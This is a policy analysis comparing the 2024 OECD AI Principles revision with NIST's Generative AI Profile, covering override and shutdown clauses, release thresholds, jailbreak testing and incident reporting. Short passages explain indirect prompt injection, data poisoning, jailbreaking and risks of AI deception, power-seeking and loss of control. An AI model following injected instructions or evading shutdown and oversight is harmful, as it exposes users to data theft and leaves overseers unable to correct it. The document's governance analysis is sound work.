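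The OECD justified the change by pointing out that people can use AI systems for tasks their designers never considered. Its examples of deliberate misuse were cyberattacks and false information. It did not mention weapons, although the G7 had listed them six months earlier. It said unintentional misuse can come from human error, unforeseen circumstances and technical failures. The report recommended "robust mechanisms and safeguards". The adopted clause leaves out "robust" and, like the 2019 version, allows the safeguards to vary with the context.

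In the same clause, the OECD replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". Its report used the new phrase without explaining why it was better. "Determination" suggests that a person makes each decision, as a loan officer does after reading a score. This does not suit a chatbot, because nobody can approve millions of replies before users see them. Oversight is looser, with people watching how a system behaves and stepping in when something goes wrong.

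The new phrase therefore covers more systems but offers less protection in each case. If a computer rejects someone's claim for a disability benefit, it matters a good deal whether an official makes the final decision or only supervises the software. The 2019 wording gave people a stronger basis for insisting that an official decide, although it presented this only as an example of a safeguard and did not make it a right.

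### Information integrity

In 2024 the OECD added misinformation (false content shared in good faith) and disinformation (false content spread to deceive) to two principles. Under principle 1.2, respect for human rights and democratic values now includes addressing false information "amplified by AI". Under principle 1.4, mechanisms should exist, where technically feasible, to "bolster information integrity". Both clauses also require respect for freedom of expression.

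The OECD was concerned that generative AI's increasingly convincing fakes could distort public debate and markets, incite violence, and harm elections and other democratic processes. It described information integrity in terms of people's ability to find accurate, evidence-based and varied sources, and presented this as part of free expression, which includes the freedom to seek and receive information. On that view, the clauses' two aims of protecting information integrity and free expression support each other, though they can still conflict when a platform decides whether to remove a particular post.

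The clause in principle 1.4 widens the meaning of safety. In 2019 the OECD illustrated safety problems with cars and home appliances. The principle now also covers false content that causes no physical injury, such as a quotation that a chatbot invents and attributes to a politician. The clause specifies no mechanism, so a developer could point to watermarks, filters or links to sources. The condition "where technically feasible" matches the one the G7 attached to content provenance, meaning records or marks that show where content came from.

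The United States was among the countries that accepted this addition in May 2024, but in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from NIST's AI framework.

### What people can find out about a system

In 2024 the OECD added a reference to a system's "capabilities and limitations" to Principle 1.3. This is useful for general-purpose models because their users often cannot tell what a model does badly. The usefulness of the other edits is harder to judge.

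Under the 2019 text, people harmed by an AI system were supposed to be able to challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. In the 2024 text, the plain information is meant to help anyone affected understand the output. It covers more, including the sources of the data, but developers and operators need to provide it only "where feasible and useful". People who want to challenge an output should get information that enables them to do so, but it no longer has to be plain.

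The OECD called for "clarifications" here and did not explain the new condition. A plausible reason is that developers can often say which factors led a scoring tool to reject a loan, but usually cannot say why a large language model chose one sentence over another. If so, the OECD adjusted the principle to what developers of generative AI could deliver. But the condition applies to every kind of system, so a lender with an explainable scoring tool can use it too.

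The OECD also changed "outcome" to "output", in line with the new definition of an AI system. An output is what the machine produces, such as a score, whereas an outcome might be that a family does not get a mortgage. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), published on the day of the revision, reports both changes the wrong way round. It says that "output" became "outcome" and that the purpose of the plain information changed from understanding to challenging. This would mean that the OECD had strengthened the position of people who want to contest a decision, but the official texts suggest that, if anything, it weakened their position.

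### The override clause

The new clause 1.4(b) is the part of the Principles closest to safety researchers' concerns. Under it, mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely take out of service AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour".

The clause comes from paragraph 51 of the Council report, which proposed it in almost the same words. The adopted version adds "as appropriate" and "safely". The OECD made the proposal in light of discussions about humans losing control of AI systems, which it called a key topic at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where governments issued the Bletchley Declaration, and at the coming summits in Korea and France. Neither version of the clause mentions loss of control, so the omission did not result from final negotiations. The report's executive summary also leaves it out, and refers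 only to potential harm and undesired behaviour.

The OECD has not explained why it kept the reason out of the text, but *Evolving with innovation*, a post on its AI policy website, offers a clue. According to the post, which reflects only its authors' opinions, the Principles address "tangible" risks such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations, while the OECD deals with hypothetical scenarios in other ways, such as by studying what is likely in the medium term. In 2024 many officials would have considered loss of control hypothetical.

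Wording about harm and bad behaviour is also easier for governments to agree on, whether or not they think people could lose control of AI. Operators need a way to withdraw a chatbot that insults customers as well as one that copies itself to other computers. The drawback is that a company can follow the clause while planning only for the rude chatbot.

In some respects the clause is stronger than earlier provisions. It applies when a system risks causing harm, even if no harm has occurred. Unlike NIST's provision on deactivating systems, it does not depend on a system's intended use, so it is easier to apply to general-purpose models.

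However, the clause does not say who should act. Most of the other duties in the Principles begin with "AI actors should", but here mechanisms "should be in place". When a developer runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it, the developer can shut it down. If the developer has published the model weights, thousands of people may have copies, and no one can withdraw them all. The text can be read to mean either that a developer should not publish the weights of a model that might need withdrawing, or that a shutdown mechanism is not "appropriate" for a model whose weights have been published.

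"Undesired behaviour" raises a similar difficulty, because the clause does not specify whose wishes count. A system that floods a rival's website with fake complaints may be doing what its operator wants. If the operator's wishes are the ones that count, the clause applies only if the harm is "undue", which the OECD did not define.

The OECD's own summaries make the override clause sound firmer than it is. The clause does not require the mechanisms to be "robust" and does not mention humans. However, the OECD's (2024) press release, which lists this change first, refers to "robust mechanisms and safeguards", and the background note that the OECD publishes with the Principles describes systems that can be decommissioned "by human interaction". Menaf's *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* attributes both ideas to the Principles themselves.

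The missing reference to people matters because the clause came from worries about loss of control, which are about whether people can still intervene. An automatic cut-off would satisfy the adopted wording without anyone being involved, though that may be the right design for a fault that spreads in seconds. The reference to human oversight in principle 1.2 fills part of this gap, since the OECD wants readers to consider the principles as a whole.

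### Did moving risk management weaken safety?

Under the OECD's 2019 safety principle, AI systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk. The principle included two means of achieving this: traceability, so that people could reconstruct what had gone wrong, and systematic risk management at every phase of a system's life. In 2024 the OECD moved both to the accountability principle, explaining that they apply to all the values-based principles and that its work on accountability had shown the need for them.

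The move makes sense because risk management covers more than safety. A company that checks its hiring software for discrimination, for example, is also managing a risk. The wording of the duty barely changed. Developers and operators should still manage risks throughout the lifecycle, now on an "ongoing" rather than a "continuous" basis.

The OECD also expanded the duty by saying that companies should adopt responsible business conduct, which in the OECD's usage includes looking for harm in their supply chains and business relationships as well as in their own operations. Where appropriate, they should co-operate with suppliers, users and others, including hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions. This could help with foundation models, where the company that builds a model and the company that uses it each know things the other needs. For example, a firm that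 puts a chatbot on a pharmacy's website would have a reason to ask the developer how the model handles questions about overdoses.

The OECD also added labour rights and intellectual property to its list of risks, which in 2019 consisted of privacy, digital security, safety and bias. It said that concern about intellectual property had "increased dramatically" with generative AI. It changed "bias" to "harmful bias" because some bias does no damage. For example, doctors would want a medical model to rate older patients as more likely to have heart disease, although this is bias in a statistical sense.

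This list now includes safety as one of several items under "human rights", alongside security and privacy. That grouping makes sense for a patient's injury from a faulty diagnosis, but it is a less natural place to look for the risk that a model helps someone attack a power grid, even though such an attack would certainly violate people's rights.

Giardini and Fritz of Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, measured the effect of the transfer. They had matched 74 types of requirement in national AI rules to the OECD principles, and after the revision they moved requirements on assessing, managing, monitoring and disclosing risks from safety to accountability. Accountability's share of all the requirements rose by 8 percent to 32 percent (they apparently mean percentage points). The safety principle's share fell by 7 percent, even though they now counted rules on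 data security and incident notification under it. The shifts were largest in North America, where accountability rose by 16 percent in Canada and the United States, and safety fell by 19 percent in Canada.

These figures don't reflect a change in any country's rules, so they cannot show that anyone became less safe. They do show how much of governments' existing work on AI safety was risk management. An official who uses the Principles as an index and looks up principle 1.4 to find out what safe development involves will find the goal, the override clause and information integrity, but the instruction to look for dangers before release is now in principle 1.5.

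On paper, the OECD spread risk management across the Principles without weakening it. The safety principle lost some practical content, but that content now appears in the next principle. A more serious weakness is that neither the earlier version nor the 2024 version describes a risk assessment in enough detail for an outsider to tell a good one from a bad one.

### The recommendations to governments

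The five recommendations to governments changed less. The OECD now encourages investment in open science and open-source tools, which it considers critical to AI's progress so far. If those tools include models with public weights, this recommendation is in some tension with the override clause. The OECD also now asks governments to make their AI rules "interoperable", so that national rules do not conflict, and to focus on outcomes when they regulate. Other additions concern social protection for displaced workers, the quality of public services, and an inclusive and sustainable digital ecosystem. The OECD also replaced the word "metrics" with "indicators".

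None of the recommendations gained a provision on frontier models. The fourth, on jobs, already had "transformation" in its 2019 heading, and both versions include a promise to workers of a "fair transition". The wording therefore doesn't support Menaf's view that the recommendation became more ambitious by moving from a labour-market "transition" to a "transformation".

### What governments told the OECD

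In a December 2023 questionnaire, the OECD asked the government delegates in its AI working party how well the Principles were working and what the main opportunities and risks of advanced AI were. It drew the questions about advanced AI from the G7's survey earlier that year.

Most respondents chose cybersecurity threats, disinformation, bias and discrimination, and risks to safety as top risks. The OECD reported these as the views of "most Adherents", but only seven respondents answered the question about risks, at a time when the Principles had 46 adherents, so a majority could be as few as four. Seventeen answered the question about opportunities, where productivity came first, followed closely by better healthcare and by innovation. In both cases respondents picked five items from a prepared list, so a risk missing from the list had little chance of ranking high. Three adherents wrote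 in other risks: threats to security, polarisation, and harm to human rights and democracy.

The answers fit the revision quite well, since it added two clauses on disinformation. But seven answers to a multiple-choice question are weak evidence of what 46 governments feared. The G7 survey, in which every respondent named disinformation, had probably done more to put it on the agenda, and the OECD cited the G7's priorities directly when it justified the change.

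The questionnaire also asked about policy priorities. Respondents most often rated the governance of advanced AI as both important and urgent. Responsible use also ranked at the top for importance, followed by people's safety, the alignment of AI systems' objectives with human values, and data governance. Alignment in this sense is a problem studied by safety researchers, but the government delegates who ranked it above data governance may have understood it more loosely, as a general wish for AI to respect human values. The OECD did not list alignment among the urgent priorities, and the revised Principles do not use the term.

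Some governments doubted that the Principles were enough for the most capable models. One wrote that they helped set out objectives, but that more work might be needed to find out how effective they were, particularly against risks from frontier systems. It also wanted better standards and assurance techniques, which check a developer's claims about its system. Others recommended examining whether the Principles applied to frontier and foundation models. Several thought regulation would have to supplement them. The most common complaint about putting the Principles into practice was that they were too general to turn into concrete measures.

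In its report, the OECD nevertheless concluded that the 2019 text was "fit for purpose overall" and needed only updating. Its main evidence that the Principles could cope with generative AI was three earlier reports, all its own or produced for the G7, that had used the Principles to organise their analysis. This shows that the five headings are broad enough to categorise the risks of generative AI, but the OECD's report did not test whether following the Principles reduces those risks.

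To show that countries were implementing principle 1.4, on safety, the OECD cited older kinds of measures: impact assessments for government software in Canada and Mexico, data records in Türkiye and the United States, and laws on self-driving cars in six countries. None of these involved testing a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities. The Council has asked for its next report by May 2029, five years after the revision.

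## What does NIST's generative AI profile add?

NIST added a supplement to its 2023 framework without changing the original text. The supplement, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile after its subtitle, lists twelve risks and 212 suggested actions. Some of the actions address questions that the OECD Principles do not, such as when to cancel a release and how to test whether a model can help with weapons. NIST leaves almost all the difficult judgments in these actions to the company.

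### The order and its deadline

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order gave the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, 270 days to produce a generative AI "companion resource" to NIST's AI framework. NIST published the profile on 26 July 2024, the day of the deadline.

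In the order, Biden asked NIST for the profile and also for guidance on secure software development, benchmarks to evaluate harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and red-teaming guidelines. The guidelines were mainly for developers of "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. NIST could therefore put detailed tests for the most capable models elsewhere, which may be why the profile has none. The profile has always been voluntary, but Biden also directed the Commerce Department to require developers of dual-use foundation models to report their red-teaming results to the government.

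### How the working group's remit shaped the actions

Much of the profile's content came from NIST's Generative AI Public Working Group, which was open to outsiders. The group worked on only four topics: governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing, and incident disclosure. NIST says the profile's suggested actions "primarily address" these topics.

The profile has actions for 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories, and NIST says it may add others later. Provenance is named in 36 of the 212 actions, and CBRN in seven. This coverage is patchier than the "comprehensive risk management techniques" described as the profile's aim in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

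Provenance also appears where it fits badly. Subcategory MAP 2.2 covers documenting the limits of a system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output, but both actions under it are about data sources and provenance. Under another action, MS-4.2-004, organisations record cases where human operators override a system's decisions. These records could provide valuable early warnings, but NIST suggests using them to find out whether the overrides "are linked to issues related to content provenance".

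The profile covers risks outside the four topics in less detail. NIST links only four actions to environmental impacts, all about measurement, so the profile contains no guidance for a company that finds its energy use is too high.

### The twelve risks

NIST chose risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and left out those it considered speculative. In a footnote, it suggests three categories for them, adapted from the UK's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*: model malfunctions, misuse by people, and effects on society. The table uses these categories. Its last column lists the framework's trustworthiness characteristics in shortened form, such as "secure" for "secure and resilient".

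| Group | Risk | What it covers | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Confabulation | False content that a model states with confidence | Fair, safe, valid, explainable |
| Malfunction | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement and hateful material; advice to commit crimes or self-harm | Safe, secure |
| Malfunction | Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination; worse results for some groups or languages; outputs that are too much alike | Fair, valid |
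| Malfunction | Value chain and component integration | Outside data, models or software that nobody can trace or has vetted properly | All seven |
| Misuse | CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design abilities for weapons and other dangerous agents | Safe, explainable |
| Misuse | Human-AI configuration | People trusting a system too much or too little, or becoming attached to it | All except secure |
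| Misuse | Information integrity | Easier production of false or misleading content, including disinformation campaigns | Accountable, safe, valid, explainable |
| Misuse | Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves | Private, safe, secure, valid |
| Misuse | Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children; intimate images of adults without their consent | Fair, safe, private |
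| Society | Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing power that models consume | Accountable, safe |
| Society | Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected works; exposure of trade secrets | Accountable, fair, private |
| All three | Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or re-identification of personal data | Accountable, private, safe, secure |

NIST was concerned that language models could help people without scientific training analyse and combine public information relevant to CBRN weapons. It cited studies in which models gave would-be attackers little help beyond what a search engine offers, and noted that making and using a biological or chemical agent still takes expertise, materials and infrastructure. A chatbot would therefore help someone who lacks knowledge more than someone who lacks a laboratory. NIST limited the studies' findings to the models tested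 and recommended continuing to monitor what AI tools can do and which data and other tools they can access. It also warned that specialised design tools trained on scientific data may do more than chatbots to help people invent harmful agents.

NIST prefers the word "confabulation" to the more common "hallucination", which some commenters thought made models sound human. It treats confabulation as a natural result of how language models work. They predict the next word from patterns in their training data, and a likely sentence can be false. A false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Models also invent citations and chains of reasoning, which make a wrong answer look well supported.

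Human-AI configuration covers risks in how people interact with AI systems. Some experts refuse to use a tool that would help them, while other people defer to a machine even when they have reason to doubt it, a habit known as automation bias. People may also form emotional ties to a chatbot. NIST warns that automation bias makes other risks worse. For example, if a system confabulates part of a patient summary, a doctor who has stopped checking summaries against the records will pass the mistake on. NIST lists this risk under misuse, which is odd because the doctor isn't misusing the system.

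Information security covers attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. Attackers can use a model to find flaws in software, write malware or compose convincing phishing emails. They can also target an AI system through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or document that the system later retrieves and follows as if its user had typed them. Security researchers had already used this technique to steal data and run malicious code on other people's machines. NIST also includes data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data to change a model's behaviour, and attacks that expose confidential model weights.

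The value-chain risk builds on NIST's 2023 warning that firms using somebody else's model may not recognise the risks. Training datasets can be too large for people to vet. Foundation models are so difficult to train that many products rely on the same few. If a pharmacy's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the pharmacy may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the model, the data or an add-on. A firm may also choose a model based on bad information, because some of the datasets that developers use to compare models contain wrong answers.

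### What the trustworthiness labels do

NIST connects the profile to its older framework by ending each risk description with the characteristics of trustworthy AI that the risk relates to. It lists "safe" for ten of the twelve risks, all except bias and intellectual property. Because those ten include risks as different as nerve agents and the environmental impact of electricity use, the label is not much help in deciding which risks to address first.

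NIST gives the CBRN risk two labels, "safe" and "explainable and interpretable", without giving a reason for either. The first fits because the framework defines a safe system as one that does not endanger human life. The second, which the framework intends to help people understand how a system works and what impact it could have, is more puzzling. NIST may have meant that developers who can see how a model works are more likely to discover hazardous knowledge in it before a user does. But explaining things clearly to users could increase the risk, because a clear explanation would help someone trying to make a poison.

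"Secure and resilient" would have been a more obvious choice, because the framework's description of resilience includes abuse and misuse of a model, and NIST used this label for dangerous and violent content.

The choice of label makes little difference in practice, because a company can go from a risk to the actions for it without looking at the characteristics. NIST says in its overview of the risks that the tables of actions and Appendix B will match risks to characteristics, but the tables match actions only to risks, and Appendix B is a bibliography.

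### How to read an action

Every action has a code. In GV-1.3-003, "GV" stands for the govern function, "1.3" for the framework's subcategory GOVERN 1.3, and "003" for the third action under it. The other functions are map (MP), measure (MS) and manage (MG). NIST prints the original subcategory above each group of actions. The subcategory describes an outcome, and the actions are suggested ways to achieve it. For instance, the outcome in GOVERN 1.3 is a process for deciding how much risk management a system needs, given the organisation's tolerance for risk.

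The profile tags each action with the risks it addresses and lists, below each group of actions, the kinds of work involved, such as "AI Development" or "Governance and Oversight". Not every action applies to every organisation, and NIST leaves organisations to work out which ones apply to them. A hospital that buys a chatbot, for example, has no control over how the chatbot's maker collected the training data.

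Suppose a company is planning a new general-purpose model and wants to deal with the CBRN risk. NIST connects that risk to the "safe" and "explainable and interpretable" characteristics, and the company can then pick out an action from each function:

1. **Govern (GV-1.3-003).** Before development starts, the company writes a test plan and a response policy so that it can "periodically evaluate whether the model may misuse CBRN information or capabilities". The same action covers offensive cyber capabilities. The wording makes the model the one doing the misusing, although NIST's description of the risk is about malicious people, so a careful company would test for both.
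2. **Map (MP-4.1-005).** The company sets rules for collecting and keeping data, taking into account the "disclosure of inappropriate CBRN information" along with illegal content, bias and leaks of personal data. It might decide, for example, to leave out papers on making viruses more transmissible.
3. **Measure (MS-2.6-006).** The company verifies that the system will "properly handle queries" that could lead to cyberattacks, extortion or the creation of weapons. NIST does not define "properly". A model that refuses every question about toxins is useless to a medical student, and one that answers them all is useful to a poisoner.
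4. **Manage (MG-3.1-004).** The company takes "reasonable measures to review training data for CBRN information" and removes it where appropriate. NIST put this action under a subcategory on third-party resources, so a developer that gathers its own data could easily miss it.

The order of the codes does not show when to take each action. The company has to clean its data before training the model and can test the model's answers only after training, but data cleaning is listed last here.

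These four actions are far more specific than anything in the OECD Principles, and a company that took them seriously would learn a good deal about its model. But none of them settles whether the company should release the model if tests show it can spot and correct a novice's mistakes in making a toxin.

### Thresholds for release

Under GV-1.3-002 in NIST's profile, organisations should "establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them when deciding whether to deploy a system, which NIST calls a "go/no-go" decision. The thresholds should reflect measurements of the system's capabilities and risks.

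This improves on the G7 code, which rules out "substantial risks" but contains neither a threshold nor a request that developers set one. A company that has written down its limit beforehand will find it harder to justify a release after a bad result. Still, the company chooses what to measure, where to put the limit and who may overrule it, and NIST does not ask it to publish any of this. The action also applies to approval for deployment, so a company that does not count use by its own staff as deployment can run a model internally for months before the threshold applies.

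### Halting development or deployment

Under GV-1.3-007, an organisation plans how it would "halt development or deployment" if a system's risks became unacceptable. Unlike the threshold for release, this plan also applies during training. It could settle in advance who has the authority to stop a training run, which is hard to decide during one.

NIST's 2023 framework said that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" if a system presented unacceptable risk, and gave three examples: imminent serious impacts, severe harm that was already happening, and catastrophic risks that were present. The profile lists the same three under GV-1.3-006, except that the third is now "large-scale risks could occur", so the danger no longer has to be present. But the recommended response is milder. An organisation that foresees such a danger should re-evaluate how much risk it tolerates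 and, under the next action, have a plan for stopping.

NIST did not withdraw the older sentence, and it says the framework's activities still apply to generative AI. Together, the two documents call for a plan and for a halt when risks are unacceptable, but the profile alone calls only for the plan. Both let the organisation decide which risks are unacceptable, and neither gives anyone outside it a say in when work may resume.

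### Switching systems off

GV-1.7-001 calls for protocols to ensure that systems are "able to be deactivated when necessary". Four actions under MANAGE 2.4 describe the procedure. The organisation sets and regularly reviews criteria for deactivating generative AI systems (MG-2.4-004). When a system meets the criteria, staff escalate the matter to whoever is in charge of risk (MG-2.4-002). The organisation also plans how to fix the problem and by when (MG-2.4-003), and how to tell people about the shutdown and what they can use instead (MG-2.4-001).

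MANAGE 2.4 itself refers to a system's intended use, but the new deactivation criteria depend on the organisation's risk tolerance, so they suit a general-purpose model better. They are also more concrete than the OECD's override clause, which does not specify who should act or when. NIST makes the organisation responsible for acting but also lets it write the criteria, so a company with a high risk tolerance can write criteria that its model will never meet.

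None of these actions includes a drill to test whether the system can be shut down. The communication plan covers "open-source models", but warning people that a model with public weights is dangerous does not remove the copies they have already downloaded.

NIST tags the deactivation actions under information security, human-AI configuration and the value chain, but none under CBRN. A company that searches by the CBRN tag will therefore find the plan for a halt and an action on retiring or retraining pre-trained models that perform outside set limits (MG-3.2-009), but it will miss the rest of the shutdown procedure.

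### Testing whether safeguards hold

A developer may train its model to refuse requests for weapons instructions and add a filter to catch any that the model doesn't refuse. Users may still be able to get around both, for example by "jailbreaking", which means wording a request so that the model's restrictions don't stop it. MS-2.6-007 addresses this: "Regularly evaluate GAI system vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures."

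Organisations should also have policies for evaluating dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards, before and after deployment, with both internal and external evaluators (GV-1.2-002). They should check that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) has not weakened the safeguards (MS-2.7-008), and keep the people who run red-teaming and similar exercises separate from those who develop the same model (MS-1.3-003). Where a system may raise national security risks, they should bring in national security professionals (GV-2.1-004).

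These actions form a reasonable outline of a testing programme, but NIST does not specify how thorough the testing should be. Two contractors working for an afternoon and a team of specialists working for a month would both satisfy MS-2.6-007, although the company would learn much only from the specialists. In an appendix, NIST warned that existing tests before deployment may be inadequate or a poor match for real use, and that attempts at jailbreaking may not systematically measure a system's reliability. It asks for independent evaluation in proportion to the risks that the organisation has identified (GV-3.2-001), so a company that has looked for few risks needs little independent evaluation.

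### Reporting incidents

Incident disclosure was one of the working group's four topics, and the profile covers record-keeping in some detail. Under its suggested actions, organisations decide the minimum contents of an incident report, such as the date, the system, a description and the people affected (GV-4.3-002). They keep track of errors, "near-misses, and negative impacts" (MG-4.3-002). After an incident, they check whether staff followed the response plan and informed the right people, including regulators "where applicable" (MG-4.3-001).

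The duty to report incidents outside the company is much weaker. MG-4.3-003 covers legally required incident reporting, and its two examples are health data breaches and self-driving car crashes. NIST noted that there were no formal channels for reporting AI incidents in general, only public databases whose operators decide case by case what to include, some of them based on how much press coverage an incident gets. The OECD definition of an incident, which NIST quotes, requires actual harm or a breach of certain legal obligations. If a tester gets a working recipe for a nerve agent out of a model and the company fixes the problem, the company has had a near miss. It should record the near miss, but these actions give it no reason to warn a competitor whose model may have the same weakness.

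One action, GV-2.1-005, is for organisations to protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that the organisation is breaking the law or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated negative risk to public safety". This matters because companies otherwise judge themselves, and employees may know of risks that their employer does not disclose. The protection would cover an engineer with alarming test results, but probably not one worried about a model the company has yet to train.

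### The profile's status in December 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Later that month, he ordered his advisers to review every policy and action that agencies had taken under it (Federal Register, 2025), which included the profile.

NIST still offers the profile for voluntary use, despite the revocation of Biden's 2023 order. In January 2025, NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) still described the profile as developed partly to fulfil that order. By June 2026 NIST had removed that description from the page, but the profile was still there. The revocation changed little for companies that use the profile, since they were never obliged to follow it. It did remove the order on which the compulsory reporting of red-teaming results was based.

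The profile's future depends more on NIST's revision of the parent framework. The White House's 2025 instructions for that revision relate to at least three of the profile's twelve risks: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts.

Newer guidance is coming out in separate documents. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on "agentic SI systems" ("SI" stands for "super intelligence") and invited comments until 18 December. The White House has also written a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finished the text in August but had not published it by September. Outsiders therefore could not compare its tests or thresholds with NIST's.

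## How did NIST decide which risks counted?

In choosing the twelve risks for its Generative AI Profile, NIST focused on "risks for which there is an existing empirical evidence base" and did not consider "speculative risks" from more advanced, future systems. It left room to add risks later as evidence came in.

NIST did not say how much evidence a risk needed, or what kind. A risk might qualify because the harm had already happened, because researchers had produced it in a test, or only because researchers had studied it. NIST included biological weapons, for example, even though its section on them opens with the words "In the future". It apparently accepted a body of research as an evidence base even when, as in this case, the research pointed to little present danger.

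### Arguments for and against the rule

Applying the same test of evidence to every risk is a fair way to choose among the concerns of a working group that had more than 2,500 members, according to NIST's parent, the Department of Commerce. NIST also had reason to be selective, because it wrote the profile for organisations of every size, and each listed risk comes with actions that take time and money. The test helps keep those actions practical, since a company has trouble telling whether a precaution works against a danger that nobody has observed.

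A proposal to NIST from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with AI that becomes smarter than people, illustrates the practical problem. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) proposed that developers of systems capable of large-scale harm make a safety case before continuing, one that would "guarantee" that the system would do no harm despite its dangerous capabilities. No developer knew how to give such a guarantee in 2024, so if NIST had adopted this, companies would probably have ignored it or signed something meaningless.

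The main objection is that the rule fits badly with NIST's own definition of risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. A test of evidence mostly concerns likelihood. Suppose one risk has a well-documented 1-in-10 chance of costing $1 million, and another has a disputed 1-in-1,000 chance of costing $1 trillion. Under NIST's rule, a company would hear only about the first. Yet the expected loss is $100,000 for the first and $1 billion for the second, and even if the disputed probability is a thousand times too high, the second is still ten times larger.

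NIST did need a filter, because with numbers like these almost any imagined disaster could earn a place on the list. But it could have asked for less evidence where the harm would be severe and the precaution a small burden. MIRI made the related point that nobody should assume that risks a company cannot measure are small.

Timing makes the objection stronger. The maker of a biased hiring tool can correct it and compensate the people it rejected, but there may be no conclusive evidence that a model can help someone start an epidemic until one has started. Test methods, secure storage for model weights and shutdown procedures take months or years to develop, so a company that waits for conclusive evidence will not have them in time.

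A middle course is to watch for new risks without requiring full precautions against each one. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, suggested this in its response to NIST's draft. It found no action in the draft for tracking emerging risks and asked for one (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024, *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*). The final profile has an action of this kind, MS-3.2-001, under which organisations set up processes to identify emergent risks and consult outsiders. This helps, but it leaves each company to identify risks that NIST could have told all of them about.

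### From the April draft to the July text

NIST published a draft of the profile on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. Accounts of the draft differ on how many risks it contained. The Department of Commerce announced 13, and a legal summary on JD Supra gave the same figure. But Murray and colleagues refer to the draft's risks by number, and the numbers end at 12. They also noticed that NIST had tagged one action with "Unknowns", a label that was not on the list of risks. Counting that label as a risk would give 13, which may explain the announcement, though this is a guess.

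The number of risks therefore stayed the same, but several of them changed.

| Draft, April 2024 | Final, July 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities | "Capabilities" added |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Now named for content in general, including hateful material |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | "Toxicity" gone from the name |
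| Environmental | Environmental Impacts | Name only |
| Human-AI Configuration | The same | "Misalignment or mis-specification of goals" gone from the definition |

Some of these changes tidied up the categories. GovAI had pointed out that the categories for toxicity and for dangerous recommendations overlapped, and had suggested reserving the bias category for inequality and discrimination. NIST's final categories are close to what GovAI suggested, though a footnote in the final text still uses the old name "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations".

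The change to the human-AI configuration risk matters more. The draft, as quoted by MIRI, included AI systems with the wrong goals under this risk. It also included deceptive abilities in models, which Murray and colleagues thought too different from people's distrust of machines to manage as the same risk. MIRI wanted to keep problems such as misplaced trust and emotional attachment under human-AI configuration, and to add a new category, misalignment, for unwanted goals, deception and power-seeking.

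NIST adopted half of MIRI's proposal. It removed misaligned goals from its final definition of human-AI configuration, leaving almost exactly the problems that MIRI wanted to keep there, but it did not create the new category. The definition therefore gives misalignment less attention than before, although MIRI had asked for more. NIST's description of the risk gives no reason for the deletion. The most likely explanation is the evidence rule, since a model's goals are hard to observe.

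NIST also cut the list of actions from more than 400 to 212. GovAI had complained that the draft marked most of its subcategories as "foundational", so several hundred actions could be considered priorities. GovAI suggested marking individual actions as core or non-core, and separating those that relied on immature technology, such as some methods for labelling AI-generated content. The shorter list is easier to use, but 212 actions are still a lot for a small company to sort through.

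### Who commented, and what they wanted

NIST lists about 80 submissions on the draft. Many came from technology companies and trade associations, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Around nine came from groups that work mainly on severe AI risks, including METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models for dangerous behaviour, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. Civil-society groups such as Public Knowledge, Queer in AI and the National Fair Housing Alliance also responded.

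These groups wanted different things from NIST. EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation in Washington, wanted it to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of the general AI risks in the 2023 framework, and to concentrate on who suffers harm and how. This would have tied the profile more closely to harms like discrimination and loss of privacy. The safety groups wanted NIST to go beyond the framework, because they thought that capable models brought dangers it did not cover. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety legislation, called for safety standards "reasonably full of operational detail" in *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI*.

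Murray and colleagues proposed six more risks: job losses from automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, loss of control, and election interference. NIST made none of them a separate risk, but its final text does mention effects on labour markets, disinformation campaigns, and "algorithmic monocultures", where many firms rely on the same model and all fail together. Loss of control does not appear among the twelve risks in any form.

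The safety groups had more success with procedures. The draft profile mentioned only existing whistleblower policies. GovAI thought companies might need policies specifically for generative AI, and the final profile includes an action on protecting whistleblowers. GovAI also wanted more prominence for thresholds at which a developer would pause. NIST kept the action on thresholds for release but still let each company set its own.

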